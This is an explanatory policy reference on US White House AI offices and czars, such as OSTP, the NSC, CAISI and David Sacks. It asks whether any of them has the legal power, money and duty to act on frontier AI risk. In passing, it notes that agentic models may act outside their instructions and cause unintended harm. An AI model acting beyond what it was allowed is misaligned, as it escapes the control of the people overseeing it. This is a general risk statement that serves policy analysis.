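# White House AI coordinators and czars as substitutes for an accountable agency

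## What would it mean for an office to own the risk from frontier AI?

Since 2018 the United States has handled artificial intelligence policy largely through White House staff. They have worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (the president's science office), for the National Security Council, or in posts that the press calls "czars". In October 2026 the administration added a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Most of these people are coordinators, who align the work of several agencies but do not run them. "Czar" is a label with no legal meaning for someone the president puts in charge of one issue across agencies. An agency is a body that Congress created or empowered, with its own staff, its own funding from Congress, and legal authority over people outside government.

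Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that can find and exploit software flaws lets attackers work faster and hit more targets. A model could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen that they could not have made alone. Developers now let models carry out long tasks with access to tools and networks, and a model may act outside its instructions and cause harm that nobody intended. The developer is usually the first to know about these risks because it trains and tests the model, and it also chooses the release date. A government that wants to act in time has to learn what the company knows and, if necessary, make it delay the release.

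### How federal power is built

Congress creates federal offices and agencies, and the president appoints people to fill them. The US District Court for the District of Columbia began its opinion in *New Mexico v. Musk* (2025) with this division of labour. Congress usually grants powers to a particular official or body, such as "the Secretary", "the Administrator" or "the Commission". Presidents use the same vocabulary. In a February 2025 order, the president referred to the heads of independent regulatory agencies, in whom "the agencies' authorities are generally vested" (Federal Register, 2025).

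The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has this kind of authority. It issues binding regulations, decides cases in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court. The president could remove its commissioners only for cause until 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended that protection by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that an agency carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power, and that the president must be able to dismiss whoever exercises it. Congress still designs the agencies and can take back their powers.

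So the president can direct these officials, and can fire most of them for refusing. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether he can also make their decisions for them. Strauss argues in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* that where Congress has given a decision to an agency, the president supervises but the agency decides. Kagan (2001), in *Presidential Administration*, read the statutes as generally leaving the president free to direct the official whom Congress named. (Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, joined the dissent in the FTC case.) Mendelson (2011) argues in *Another Word on the President's Statutory Authority Over Agency Action* that a law that names a "Secretary" restricts the president's choice of who will be primarily responsible. She adds that how this legal question is answered may make little difference to how far agencies resist presidential supervision.

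For example, President Trump decided to let railways carry liquefied natural gas in approved tank cars, although Congress had given that safety question to the secretary of transportation. Anyone who thinks the president may only oversee such decisions would object. But even on the broadest view of presidential power, the department had to issue the rule, because Congress had given it the power to do so. The FTC ruling strengthens the president's position in such disputes but gives his staff no additional authority.

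Those staff work in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly. *Executive Order 8248* (Roosevelt, 1939) set out its first divisions, among them the White House Office, for the president's personal aides, and the Bureau of the Budget, now the Office of Management and Budget. The order gave the aides called administrative assistants "no authority over anyone in any department or agency" beyond their own personnel, and forbade them to come between the president and any department head. The modern Executive Office is more mixed, so being part of the White House does not determine what an office can do. *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (Riccard and Brass, 2023) describes a budget office with numerous statutory duties. Its director needs Senate confirmation, while most White House advisers do not.

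The president also can't easily delegate his own legal powers to an adviser. The US Code's *General authorization to delegate functions; publication of delegations* lets him delegate them to the head of a department or agency, or to an official whose post requires Senate confirmation, but an ordinary senior adviser is neither.

### Why an adviser cannot sign the order

The Constitution also limits who may issue a binding order to a company. Under its Appointments Clause, the president appoints "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent. Congress may by law let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers, who work under a more senior officer's supervision. Everybody else on the federal payroll is an employee. Under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Lucia v. SEC*, an officer holds a "continuing" position established by law and exercises "significant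 authority" under the laws of the United States.

The phrase "significant authority" goes back to *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Senator James Buckley of New York and others had sued over the campaign finance law of the day. According to the Federal Election Commission's summary, part of their challenge was to how the commission's members were appointed. Members of Congress had picked several of them. The Supreme Court held that people who were not officers could collect and publish information and investigate, because this was close enough to what a congressional committee does. Only properly appointed officers could make rules, issue advisory opinions, decide who was eligible for public funds and sue violators. In *Lucia* the Court held that the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who hear witnesses, rule on evidence and issue initial decisions, were also officers, even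 though the commission could review their decisions.

Giving advice does not by itself make someone an officer. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), a memorandum from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, staff who "merely assist or act as the agents of superior officers" do not need to be appointed as officers.

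The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that recommends screenings and other preventive care, crossed that line. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) describes how, drawing on the 2025 Supreme Court case *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*. In 1999 the panel only gave advice, and its members were employees rather than officers. In 2010 Congress required private insurers to cover certain care that the panel recommended, at no cost to the patient. The members became officers because their recommendations now bound companies. The Court upheld their appointments because Congress had given the health secretary power to appoint them, and the secretary could remove them and block their recommendations.

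The same reasoning applies to an AI adviser as to the panel. Developers don't have to obey an adviser who only gives advice. If Congress made the adviser's recommendations binding on developers, the adviser would hold an office and would have to be appointed in one of the ways the Constitution allows. A person whose post has no basis in statute cannot lawfully sign an order that a company must follow.

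The White House has said much the same under oath. In February 2025, several states were suing over the role of Elon Musk, then a senior adviser to President Trump who, according to the states, was running a cost-cutting project, the Department of Government Efficiency. In *Declaration of Joshua Fisher* (Fisher, 2025), the White House's director of administration swore that Musk, like other senior advisers, had no authority to make government decisions himself and could "only advise the President and communicate the President's directives".

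Whether Musk kept to that is disputed. Judge Tanya Chutkan wrote, in a passage quoted by Law & Crime, that a president may not create an agency by executive order and shield its head as "an 'adviser' in name only". She was describing the plaintiffs' claims, which they had not proved. In March 2026 she let at least part of a related suit by nonprofit organisations proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *US Must Face Claims of Musk Power Overreach as Trump Adviser* (2026) reported. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Appointments Clause applies to a person who uses an officer's powers from a post that no law established, and the Congressional Research Service lists the question as open. Even if the government won on that point, advisers would still have no power to bind anyone, because the ruling would mean only that the challengers had sued on the wrong ground.

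An adviser's practical influence therefore depends on the president's authority and on the legal powers of other officials. The adviser can relay the president's instruction to an official who has the legal power to act on it. If Congress has given nobody that power, no official can carry out the instruction.

### Six tests of ownership

An office owns a risk if it has the power, the means and the duty to act on it, and must answer for failing to do so. The six tests below spell out this definition. They were written for this reference and are not set by any court or statute, and another writer might choose different ones.

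1. The office has legal power to make developers disclose what they know, test their models or stop a release. Requests do not count, and neither do agreements that a developer can walk away from.
2. It has its own money and its own technical staff, enough to check a developer's results instead of taking them on trust.
3. It has a legal duty to act, so that ignoring a serious warning would break the law.
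4. It gets information on models and incidents regularly, whether or not anybody at the company feels like calling.
5. It has a named head who answers to Congress, the courts and the public.
6. It survives a change of president.

The tests are separate because an office can meet some and fail others. Legal power is the hardest to do without. A well-funded laboratory with excellent information and no power over developers can usefully warn people, but it cannot stop a release. Power without information is not much better, since an office cannot halt a model it doesn't know about. Information may be easier for Congress to supply than power, because after *Buckley* it can let people who are not officers gather facts and investigate, at least where that work serves its own lawmaking.

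Money and staff are limited inside the White House. The account that pays White House salaries covered 388 full-time positions in fiscal year 2025, with an estimated 461 for 2026, including the press office and the staff who deal with Congress, according to USAFacts' *White House staff definition*. A team that can test a frontier model has to come from somewhere else or be paid for from a separate budget.

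An adviser's lack of a duty to act is easy to overlook, because a diligent adviser may act anyway. Roosevelt's order had his assistants help the president "in such matters as he may direct", which still describes the job well. If the president loses interest in a subject, an adviser who drops it has done nothing wrong. An office's survival depends partly on how it was created, since a president can revoke an executive order but only Congress can repeal a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Office of the President* notes that some units of the Executive Office have lasted for decades while others were brief experiments, and attributes the difference largely to how useful each president finds them.

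The list does not include independence from the president, because hardly any regulator could meet that requirement after the FTC ruling. An agency head whom the president can fire at any time still holds the power while in office, and has to account for using it or not using it.

The president has some claim to own the risk already, with advisers merely acting on his behalf. He is elected, has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and takes the public blame when things go wrong. But he too needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to order a private company to hold back a product, and he cannot personally follow every developer's test results. Calling him the owner doesn't settle who reads those results or what that person may do about them.

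### A dangerous capability, a week before release

Suppose a developer's testers find that a new model can break into a water utility's control systems with almost no human help. The model is due for release in a week, customers are waiting, and a competitor is close behind.

Suppose first that Congress has created an agency that licenses frontier models. No such agency exists, so the details here are invented, but apart from licensing, its powers are of the kind the FTC already holds in its own field. The company's licence requires it to report a finding like this within a day. On Tuesday the report arrives, and the agency's engineers get access to the model and repeat the test. By Thursday they have confirmed the result, and the head of the agency signs an order suspending the release. The company can contest the order, first before an in-house judge and then in court. If it releases the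 model anyway, the agency can sue, and a judge can order the company to stop. If the agency fails to act on the report, its head has neglected a legal duty, and a Senate committee knows who to question.

Plenty could still go wrong. The engineers might be too few or too slow, or might misread the result and hold up a harmless product for months. A commission with vacancies might lack a quorum. The president might side with the company, dismiss the head and appoint someone who will lift the order. That last case is the most serious, and the law would mostly allow it, but an official would still have to sign the reversal and defend it.

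Without the agency, a White House adviser learns of the finding only if the company decides to call or an official who has heard about it passes it on. If the company calls on Tuesday, the adviser has no engineers to send, but can ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, to test the model if the company consents. The adviser can also brief the president that afternoon, get half a dozen agencies into a meeting by evening, and telephone the chief executive to ask for a delay. The chief executive may well agree, because few companies want a public fight with the White House over a water supply. The release could be on hold by Wednesday, a day before the agency would have signed anything.

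If the chief executive says no, the adviser has no power to order the company to comply. The adviser can go back to the president, who can instruct any department head to step in, but the instruction works only if Congress has already given that official a power that covers this release. Government lawyers might find one in a law written for another purpose, but they would have only until Monday, and the company's lawyers would soon be in court arguing that the law does not apply. If the government finds no such power, the company can release the model on schedule without disobeying any order.

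## What do the standing White House offices have in law, money and staff?

The adviser in that example would probably work in one of a few permanent White House bodies. OSTP handles science and technology, and the National Security Council staff handles foreign and military policy. OSTP also houses the National AI Initiative Office and works alongside two councils, one of agency heads and one of outside experts. These bodies are more secure than a czar because most are established by statute, and OSTP has a Senate-confirmed director and an annual appropriation. But Congress set them up to advise the president and organise federal research, and none of them can require anything of a company that trains frontier models.

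### The Office of Science and Technology Policy

Before 1976, presidents got their science advice from boards and committees that had no basis in statute. Blevins (2023) notes in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service overview, that new presidents often disbanded these bodies and then had to form others when they needed advice. President Nixon abolished the whole structure. Congress responded by creating OSTP in the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976, and the office has continued through nine changes of president.

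The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The director's work under the US Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the sections after it all concerns the government itself. The director advises the president on the scientific side of national problems, evaluates the federal research effort, helps the budget office review agencies' planned research spending, and helps the president coordinate agencies' research programmes.

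The law also lets the president assign the director other functions. If Congress gave the president the power to hold back models, he could delegate it to OSTP the same day, because the director, unlike an ordinary senior adviser, holds a Senate-confirmed post. Congress has not given him that power.

OSTP's access to information is limited too. It must "gather timely and authoritative information" about significant developments in technology, and a dangerous new capability would surely count as one. But under the Act, the director uses the facilities and information of private organisations "with their consent" (quoted in Blevins and Roan, 2023, *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*), so a developer can decline to share a bad test result.

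Many people do respond to OSTP when they have something to gain. In 2025 it asked the public what the administration's AI Action Plan should include, and its director, Michael Kratsios, said about 10,000 responses came in (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). AI companies were among those who responded. They had a chance to influence the plan, but that incentive would not lead a company to report that its own model had failed a safety test.

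OSTP's budget is tiny. The White House asked for $7.965 million for fiscal year 2027, the level that Congress provided in 2025 and 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Congress had appropriated almost exactly the same sum in 2023. That pays for few people: the White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026), its budget chapter for these offices, shows 24 full-time equivalents at OSTP in 2025 and an estimated 33 in both 2026 and 2027. (Two half-time workers make one full-time equivalent.)

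OSTP has always had more staff than it pays for because it borrows people. Agencies lend it civil servants, known as detailees, and usually keep paying them. Universities and nonprofits send staff for a year or two, and scientific societies pay for fellows. Blevins and Roan report that 43 of OSTP's 71 people came through one of these routes in February 2020. By October 2022 the office's published staff list had 136 names, while its own budget had paid for only 26 full-time equivalents that year. The 33 posts for 2027 are therefore a poor guide to how many people will work there.

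Borrowing staff lets a small office bring in specialists quickly, but it raises the question of who pays them. Politico reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had helped fund a nonprofit that supported the salaries of officials across the Biden administration, at least two of them at OSTP. A watchdog group called this a serious conflict of interest. Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, denied any undue influence, said it was one of more than 20 contributors, and called OSTP "chronically underfunded", which is hard to dispute. If OSTP ever had to judge whether a developer's safety tests were good enough, it would need experts whose salaries did not depend on anyone with a stake in the answer.

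The 1976 Act leaves the office's internal structure largely to the president. It authorises up to four associate directors, whom the Senate must confirm, but does not require the president to name any. In the 45 years to 2022, confirmed appointees held all four posts at once for about five years in total. As of July 2023, President Biden had nominated nobody for these posts and had put deputies who needed no confirmation in charge of the policy teams. He had also left the post of chief technology officer empty, although the government's AI advisory committee had urged him to fill it for the sake of consistent AI policy.

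When Biden took office in 2021, OSTP went from three divisions to six teams, and he brought the science adviser into the Cabinet for the first time. His first director, Eric Lander, resigned in February 2022 after an investigation into bullying, and the Senate did not confirm his successor, Arati Prabhakar, until September. The change in 2025 was faster, with the Senate confirming Kratsios on 25 March by 74 votes to 25, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *Office of Science and Technology Policy*.

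The more important change in 2025 was in policy. Kratsios told the CSIS audience that fear had driven almost all of the Biden administration's decisions on AI, and that the new team needed to turn the page. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. OSTP's statute did not prevent this, because it does not specify what AI policy should be. An office with this mandate can serve a president who wants developers to test their models before release, and then one who thinks that such rules hold the industry back.

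Its defenders would say that a president's office should work this way. John Hamre, president of the think tank that hosted Kratsios, argued at the same event that AI cuts across every department and no single one can lead on it, so the work has to happen in the president's office. He added that he would like a science department, but that creating one would mean taking things away from the others. His argument explains well why someone in the White House should write the plan. It is less relevant when a model is due for release next week and the government needs someone who can stop a company from taking a specific action.

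### The council of agencies and its AI committee

OSTP does much of its coordinating through the National Science and Technology Council, which President Clinton created by executive order in 1993. Its members are the heads of departments and agencies with large science programmes. Officials from OSTP and the agencies jointly chair its committees, which do most of the council's work. The council has no appropriation for coordinating research programmes and depends on OSTP's staff and people sent by the agencies.

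In May 2018 the first Trump administration set up a Select Committee on AI within this council to bring together senior officials who run AI research. Congress then required such a committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the White House assigned the role to the existing one. Under the US Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the OSTP director co-chairs the committee with an official from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, with the second chair rotating every year. An agency is represented only if its head and the OSTP director agree.

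The committee must write a strategic plan for federal AI research and update it at least every three years. It also proposes a joint research budget each year and reports to many congressional committees. The plan must cover safety and security research, among many other subjects, so the committee can influence what research on dangerous models the government funds, but it has no authority over the models themselves.

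Even this limited task has proved difficult. In May 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent OSTP seven priority recommendations, summarised by Blevins and Roan. These included making better use of the council's committees to sustain joint priorities and finding ways to track whether agencies were making progress. OSTP also published neither a current chart of the council's structure nor a list of its legal duties, which made it hard for Congress to check for itself.

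### The National AI Initiative Office

The National AI Initiative Office is the only White House office that Congress created specifically for AI. The 2020 Act that established it was part of a large annual defence bill, which President Trump vetoed because it did not deal with Section 230, a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. According to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*, the Senate overrode the veto in January 2021. The Trump administration then opened the office days before leaving power.

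The OSTP director appoints the head of the office, without any vote in the Senate. The law gives that person four duties:

- support the interagency committee and an outside advisory committee
- act as the contact point on federal AI activities for agencies, companies, universities, states and others
- hold regular public outreach
- help agencies make use of the technology and expertise that the research programme produces

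The statute makes the office a "contact point" to "exchange technical and programmatic information". Companies may exchange as much or as little as they like, so this role does not guarantee early warnings from developers. The Act also does not authorise anyone connected with the programme to direct or interfere with an intelligence activity, or to change the classification of intelligence information. If an intelligence agency learned that a foreign group was misusing an American model, the office could not order a response.

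Congress gave the office no budget and expected the agencies that do AI research to contribute. The law requires OSTP only to estimate each year what the office needs and send Congress the estimate with "an agreed summary of contributions". Congress had used firmer language for a sister office that coordinates quantum research, writing that agencies "shall" make the funds available. In practice, neither office had its own budget in 2023. Older coordinating offices, which agencies fund according to their research spending, each had between $2.9 million and $8.1 million in fiscal year 2020.

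OSTP did not produce the estimate. When Blevins and Roan looked for it in the papers accompanying the president's 2023 budget, they found a joint report from the AI office and a computing programme. The report stated that it met the office's reporting obligations but left out the figure that the statute requires. Even a simple duty to report a number means little if nobody enforces it, and Blevins and Roan suggested that Congress ask for the estimate.

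The National AI Advisory Committee, the outside panel that the office supports, reported in May 2023 that the office had run on three full-time detailees and nine advisers in total for most of its early years. The panel warned that the office could not keep up with its legal duties without more staff, and recommended at least six permanent employees. Six people can organise meetings and write reports, but even then they could not have repeated a developer's safety tests, and frontier models have become far more capable since.

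The office's first director was Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who had joined OSTP in 2018 and stayed on when Biden took over. On 15 August 2022 she announced that she was leaving government, MeriTalk (2022) reported. LittleSis' *National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO)*, an entry in a public database of influential people, later listed Wade Shen among the office's leadership and staff, without a title or dates. The deputy director, Mark Latonero, also left to join the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, according to NIST's *Mark Latonero (Fed)*. Parker returned in 2025 as OSTP's second-in-command. She left again after the AI plan was published, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*.

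The office still existed on paper in 2025, when GAO counted it among ten groups with a role in overseeing or advising on the government's AI work. It is much less clear whether anyone works there in 2026, because the White House budget gives a single staffing figure for all of OSTP, and its description of OSTP's work mentions the National Science and Technology Council but not the AI office. The AI office's statute does not stop a president from leaving it with very little to do. The research initiative that the office serves ends on 1 January 2031 unless Congress renews it.

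### The National Security Council

The National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council to advise the president on how to integrate domestic, foreign and military policy. Its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state and defence. Its staff do the daily work under the national security adviser, whom the president appoints without Senate confirmation. They draft presidential decisions, bring the departments together, and settle disputes or refer them to the president.

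Under Biden, the National Security Council's staff included a directorate for technology and national security, and a deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. Their work on AI led to an October 2024 national security memorandum that made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers willing to have their models tested. The staff had enough influence to get the president to assign the testing to a particular body, but the testing remained voluntary because no law required it.

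That arrangement depended on staff the next president did not have to keep. In May 2025 the Trump administration sharply reduced the council's staff, putting many on leave and sending others back to their home departments. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, presented the cuts as a return to the council's original purpose. The 1947 Act does not mention a technology directorate, so no act of Congress protected it.

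The budget shows only part of the reduction. According to White House figures, the council's paid staff falls from 61 full-time equivalents in 2025 to 55 in 2026. That count excludes most of the people who work for the council, because they are on loan from other departments that pay them, so it doesn't change when they leave. For 2027, the White House requested $14.157 million for the council, about a quarter less than the roughly $19 million Congress appropriated for 2026. Even the National Cyber Director, who runs a separate White House cybersecurity office, would get more, at $17.1 million.

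The council still has a role in AI policy. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to issue binding cybersecurity directives to federal agencies after consulting the council's staff. The staff can improve a directive, delay it or argue against it to the president, but CISA has the legal power to issue it.

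### The president's outside advisers

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is an advisory body with no statute behind it, though its often famous members make it easy to mistake for a governing body. President George H. W. Bush created it by executive order in 1990, and later presidents have reissued or rewritten the order, as Biden and Trump each did in their first days in office in 2021 and 2025. Each president also picks new members, so little besides the name carries over between administrations.

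The council is legally a federal advisory committee. The law governing such committees limits them to giving advice unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, and leaves decisions to the president or a federal officer. Blevins describes the council as a panel of people from outside government, co-chaired by the OSTP director, staffed by OSTP and funded by the Energy Department. It can recommend that the government test frontier models, but it has no laboratory and runs no programme. David Sacks, until then the White House's AI adviser, moved to the council in 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

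### Would a body outside the White House be steadier?

Departments have less turnover and larger budgets than the White House offices, but the history of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a reason not to expect too much from moving frontier AI to one. CAISI is not a full agency, because it tests models only when developers agree. But it is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has its own statute and a Senate-confirmed head, and it does technical work that the White House offices cannot do.

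The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 without a statute of its own. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and narrowed its work. According to TechYes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*, he wanted its evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, which probably meant Chinese models such as DeepSeek. These are serious subjects and a narrower brief might have helped a small team, but one cabinet secretary changed the institute's name and purpose without a vote in Congress.

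The leadership has also been unsteady. In April 2026 the Commerce Department planned to make Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, director, but then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quoted an official as saying only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The director then resigned after three months, as The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reported. OSTP's leadership was less unsettled in 2022, when the office went seven months without a confirmed director.

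In June 2026 White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing reported that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations by then. Companies would keep submitting models, but most results would stay within a classified process run by national security agencies. The Standing is an anonymous news tracker, so its details need some caution. But *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, supports the general account by citing a Wall Street Journal article about the White House reining in the unit.

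There may be good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers. But the order fit poorly with the administration's budget request. In April the administration had asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding by about $16 million, to $27 million, in 2027, and the House Science Committee notes that $5 million of the increase was for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". It also proposed cutting NIST as a whole by more than half, although about two-thirds of that cut came from dropping one-off projects Congress had added. If Congress approves the increase, CAISI will have more than three times OSTP's budget.

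CISA has its own statute but has not fared much better than CAISI, which has none and may have been easier to pressure for that reason. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that has criticised the administration, wrote in 2026 that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. It had also had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office, and the White House wanted to cut another $700 million from its budget. After such losses, an agency can still have all its legal powers but too few experienced people to use them well.

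White House offices and agencies differ less than they seem to in staff turnover and pressure from the president, but they differ more in legal power. Even in its reduced state, CISA can issue binding directives to federal agencies, and a later president could rebuild it without asking Congress to create those powers again. If a later president doubled OSTP's staff and filled every vacancy in the National AI Initiative Office, neither office would gain any power over a developer.

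The table compares the White House bodies with CAISI. Budget figures are requests for fiscal year 2027, and "paid posts" are full-time equivalents on each body's own payroll.

| Office | Statute | Head | Money | Staff | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP | 1976 Act | Director, confirmed by the Senate | $7.965 million | 33 paid posts, plus people on loan | None; can ask for information |
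| Select Committee on AI | Formed in 2018; the 2020 Act requires a committee of this kind | OSTP director and a rotating agency official | No budget of its own | Officials from member agencies | None |
| National AI Initiative Office | 2020 Act, for an initiative that ends in 2031 | Director, chosen by the OSTP director | No budget of its own; agencies are supposed to contribute | Three full-time detailees for most of its early life; unclear in 2026 | None; acts as a contact point |
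| National Security Council staff | 1947 Act | National security adviser, chosen by the president alone | $14.157 million | 55 paid posts, plus people on loan | None; can bring a case to the president |
| PCAST | None; executive orders | Co-chairs, including the OSTP director | Energy Department pays | Outside advisers, with help from OSTP | None |
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | None of its own; part of NIST | Director, chosen by the Commerce Department | $27 million | Own technical staff; NIST's request includes 34 new AI posts | None; tests models if developers agree |

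## What powers did the appointed AI advisers hold?

Presidents Biden and Trump also chose people to lead on AI from the White House. Under Biden, the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, chaired a council of department heads, and Ben Buchanan served as special adviser for AI. Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist who kept working at his investment firm, and Sriram Krishnan handled AI on Sacks's small team. None of the four could impose binding requirements on a developer, so they had to rely on persuasion, which Sacks was often good at.

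### Biden's council of department heads

Biden set up the White House AI Council in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI. According to the White House text, the council's job was to coordinate agencies so that they developed AI policies effectively, carried them out on time and dealt with industry. The order made the deputy chief of staff for policy the chair, so Reed, who already held that post, led the council.

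The order listed 28 other members, including the heads of every Cabinet department except Interior, the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the directors of OSTP and the budget office. Any of them could send someone in their place. Reed could invite more people, including the heads of independent regulators, and could set up smaller groups within the council.

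The council could not decide anything on its members' behalf. The order gave it no voting rule and left each department's legal authority intact. If two secretaries disagreed about a rule on AI, Reed could call them in, press for a compromise and take the dispute to the president, but he could not settle it himself. He had even less power over independent regulators. The order instructed the education secretary to produce guidance on AI within a year, but only "encouraged" the Federal Communications Commission to consider steps such as fighting AI-assisted robocalls.

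Still, Reed was better placed than most coordinators. A deputy chief of staff works full time near the president, and department heads have good reason to respond to him. Buchanan, an academic who had written about cybersecurity, had no department to support him, and the council's membership list did not include a special adviser for AI. He depended on more senior people to turn his advice into policy.

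When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the council lost its legal basis, but the departments kept their powers because those powers had never come from the council.

### An investor as AI and crypto czar

Trump announced on 5 December 2024 that Sacks would be his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Lai and Lowenkron reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) that the position was new and that Trump said Sacks would "guide policy" in both fields. Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that summer. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), Sacks told Trump's team he would join if he could stay at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded.

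Within days of Sacks's selection, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) warned that private interests could benefit from government authority, and quoted Time magazine's remark that nobody knew how much power the role had. In a Senate Banking Committee (2025) letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that Trump's team had scaled the job back because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or go through confirmation as a full-time employee. The reported concern about confirmation is odd, since most full-time White House advisers don't need it. Sacks said he had got the role he asked for, splitting his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley.

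His formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 January, gave him two tasks, both of which he shared with the president's science adviser and national security adviser:

- write an AI action plan within 180 days
- review what agencies had done under Biden's revoked order, and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way

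Sacks could help draw up the list of Biden-era measures to drop, but the order left it to agency heads, not him, to suspend, revise or rescind their agencies' actions, as far as the law allowed.

The order also gave Sacks a smaller part than his two colleagues. Only they decided which agency heads to involve in the action plan. The budget director had to revise two Biden administration memoranda on AI in coordination with the science adviser but not with Sacks. The House Science Committee (2026) wrote that OSTP had led the work on the action plan and would oversee what came of it, although Sacks often gets credit for the plan and the Times described him as one of its drafters.

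He also chaired a presidential working group on digital asset markets and co-chaired PCAST, the council of outside advisers. LegisTrack's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025) shows that another January order attached the co-chair seat to his post.

Executive Order 14179's stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for purposes including prosperity and security. The order did not make him responsible for dangerous models.

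Krishnan had even less of a formal role in that order, which did not mention his post. Smith (2025), in *David Sacks’ rules for success in Trump’s Washington*, described him as a venture capitalist who focused on AI while a colleague, Bo Hines, led on crypto until summer 2025. Much of Krishnan's work seems to have been contact with companies. One senior AI executive told Smith that he heard from the White House more in a week than he had in four years under Biden.

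### What Sacks achieved

Smith thought that Sacks was perhaps the most effective representative of American business in Trump's Washington. He spoke to a dozen people who had dealt with Sacks, including officials, lobbyists and executives, and they described someone who was loyal to Trump in public, knew his industries well, and took the trouble to win over the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Smith noted that White House czars have long been something of a joke because they tend to be spokespeople who don't run anything, but Sacks did better than that, at least from the industry's point of view.

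Sacks's influence was clearest on chip exports. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced AI chips abroad, partly to keep them from China's military. Sacks argued inside the White House that America would benefit more if the world built on its technology, a view he shared with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the Times, he worked to remove the restrictions, then flew to the Middle East in May 2025 and struck a deal to send 500,000 chips to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China would get access to them. In July, Sacks and Huang argued in the Oval Office for selling directly to China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended.

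The Commerce Department handles export licences, so Sacks did not license any chips himself, and Nvidia said that Lutnick was its main contact on foreign sales. But Sacks could arrange for a chief executive to meet the president, who then made the decision immediately.

David Sacks had a harder time when he needed Congress. In July 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which he had promoted. The act set rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant price of one dollar. But he also wanted to block state AI laws, and some Senate Republicans would not support a measure to do so. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered "onerous". Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, called the order a major victory for Sacks, who had failed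 several times to get the idea through. Sacks said the country needed a single national framework, but the order could not create one by itself because it did not cancel the state laws.

Some of Sacks's sharpest critics were on the right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understood the risks better. He told NPR that he was less worried about Sacks's investments than about his judgment, and that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved ten times more regulation than AI. "Where's the risk mitigation?" he asked. When Sacks left, The Verge's *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* quoted Michael Toscano, a conservative policy advocate, calling him "a political disaster". According to The Verge, the campaign against state laws had alienated Republican governors and populists and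 made other policies harder to pass.

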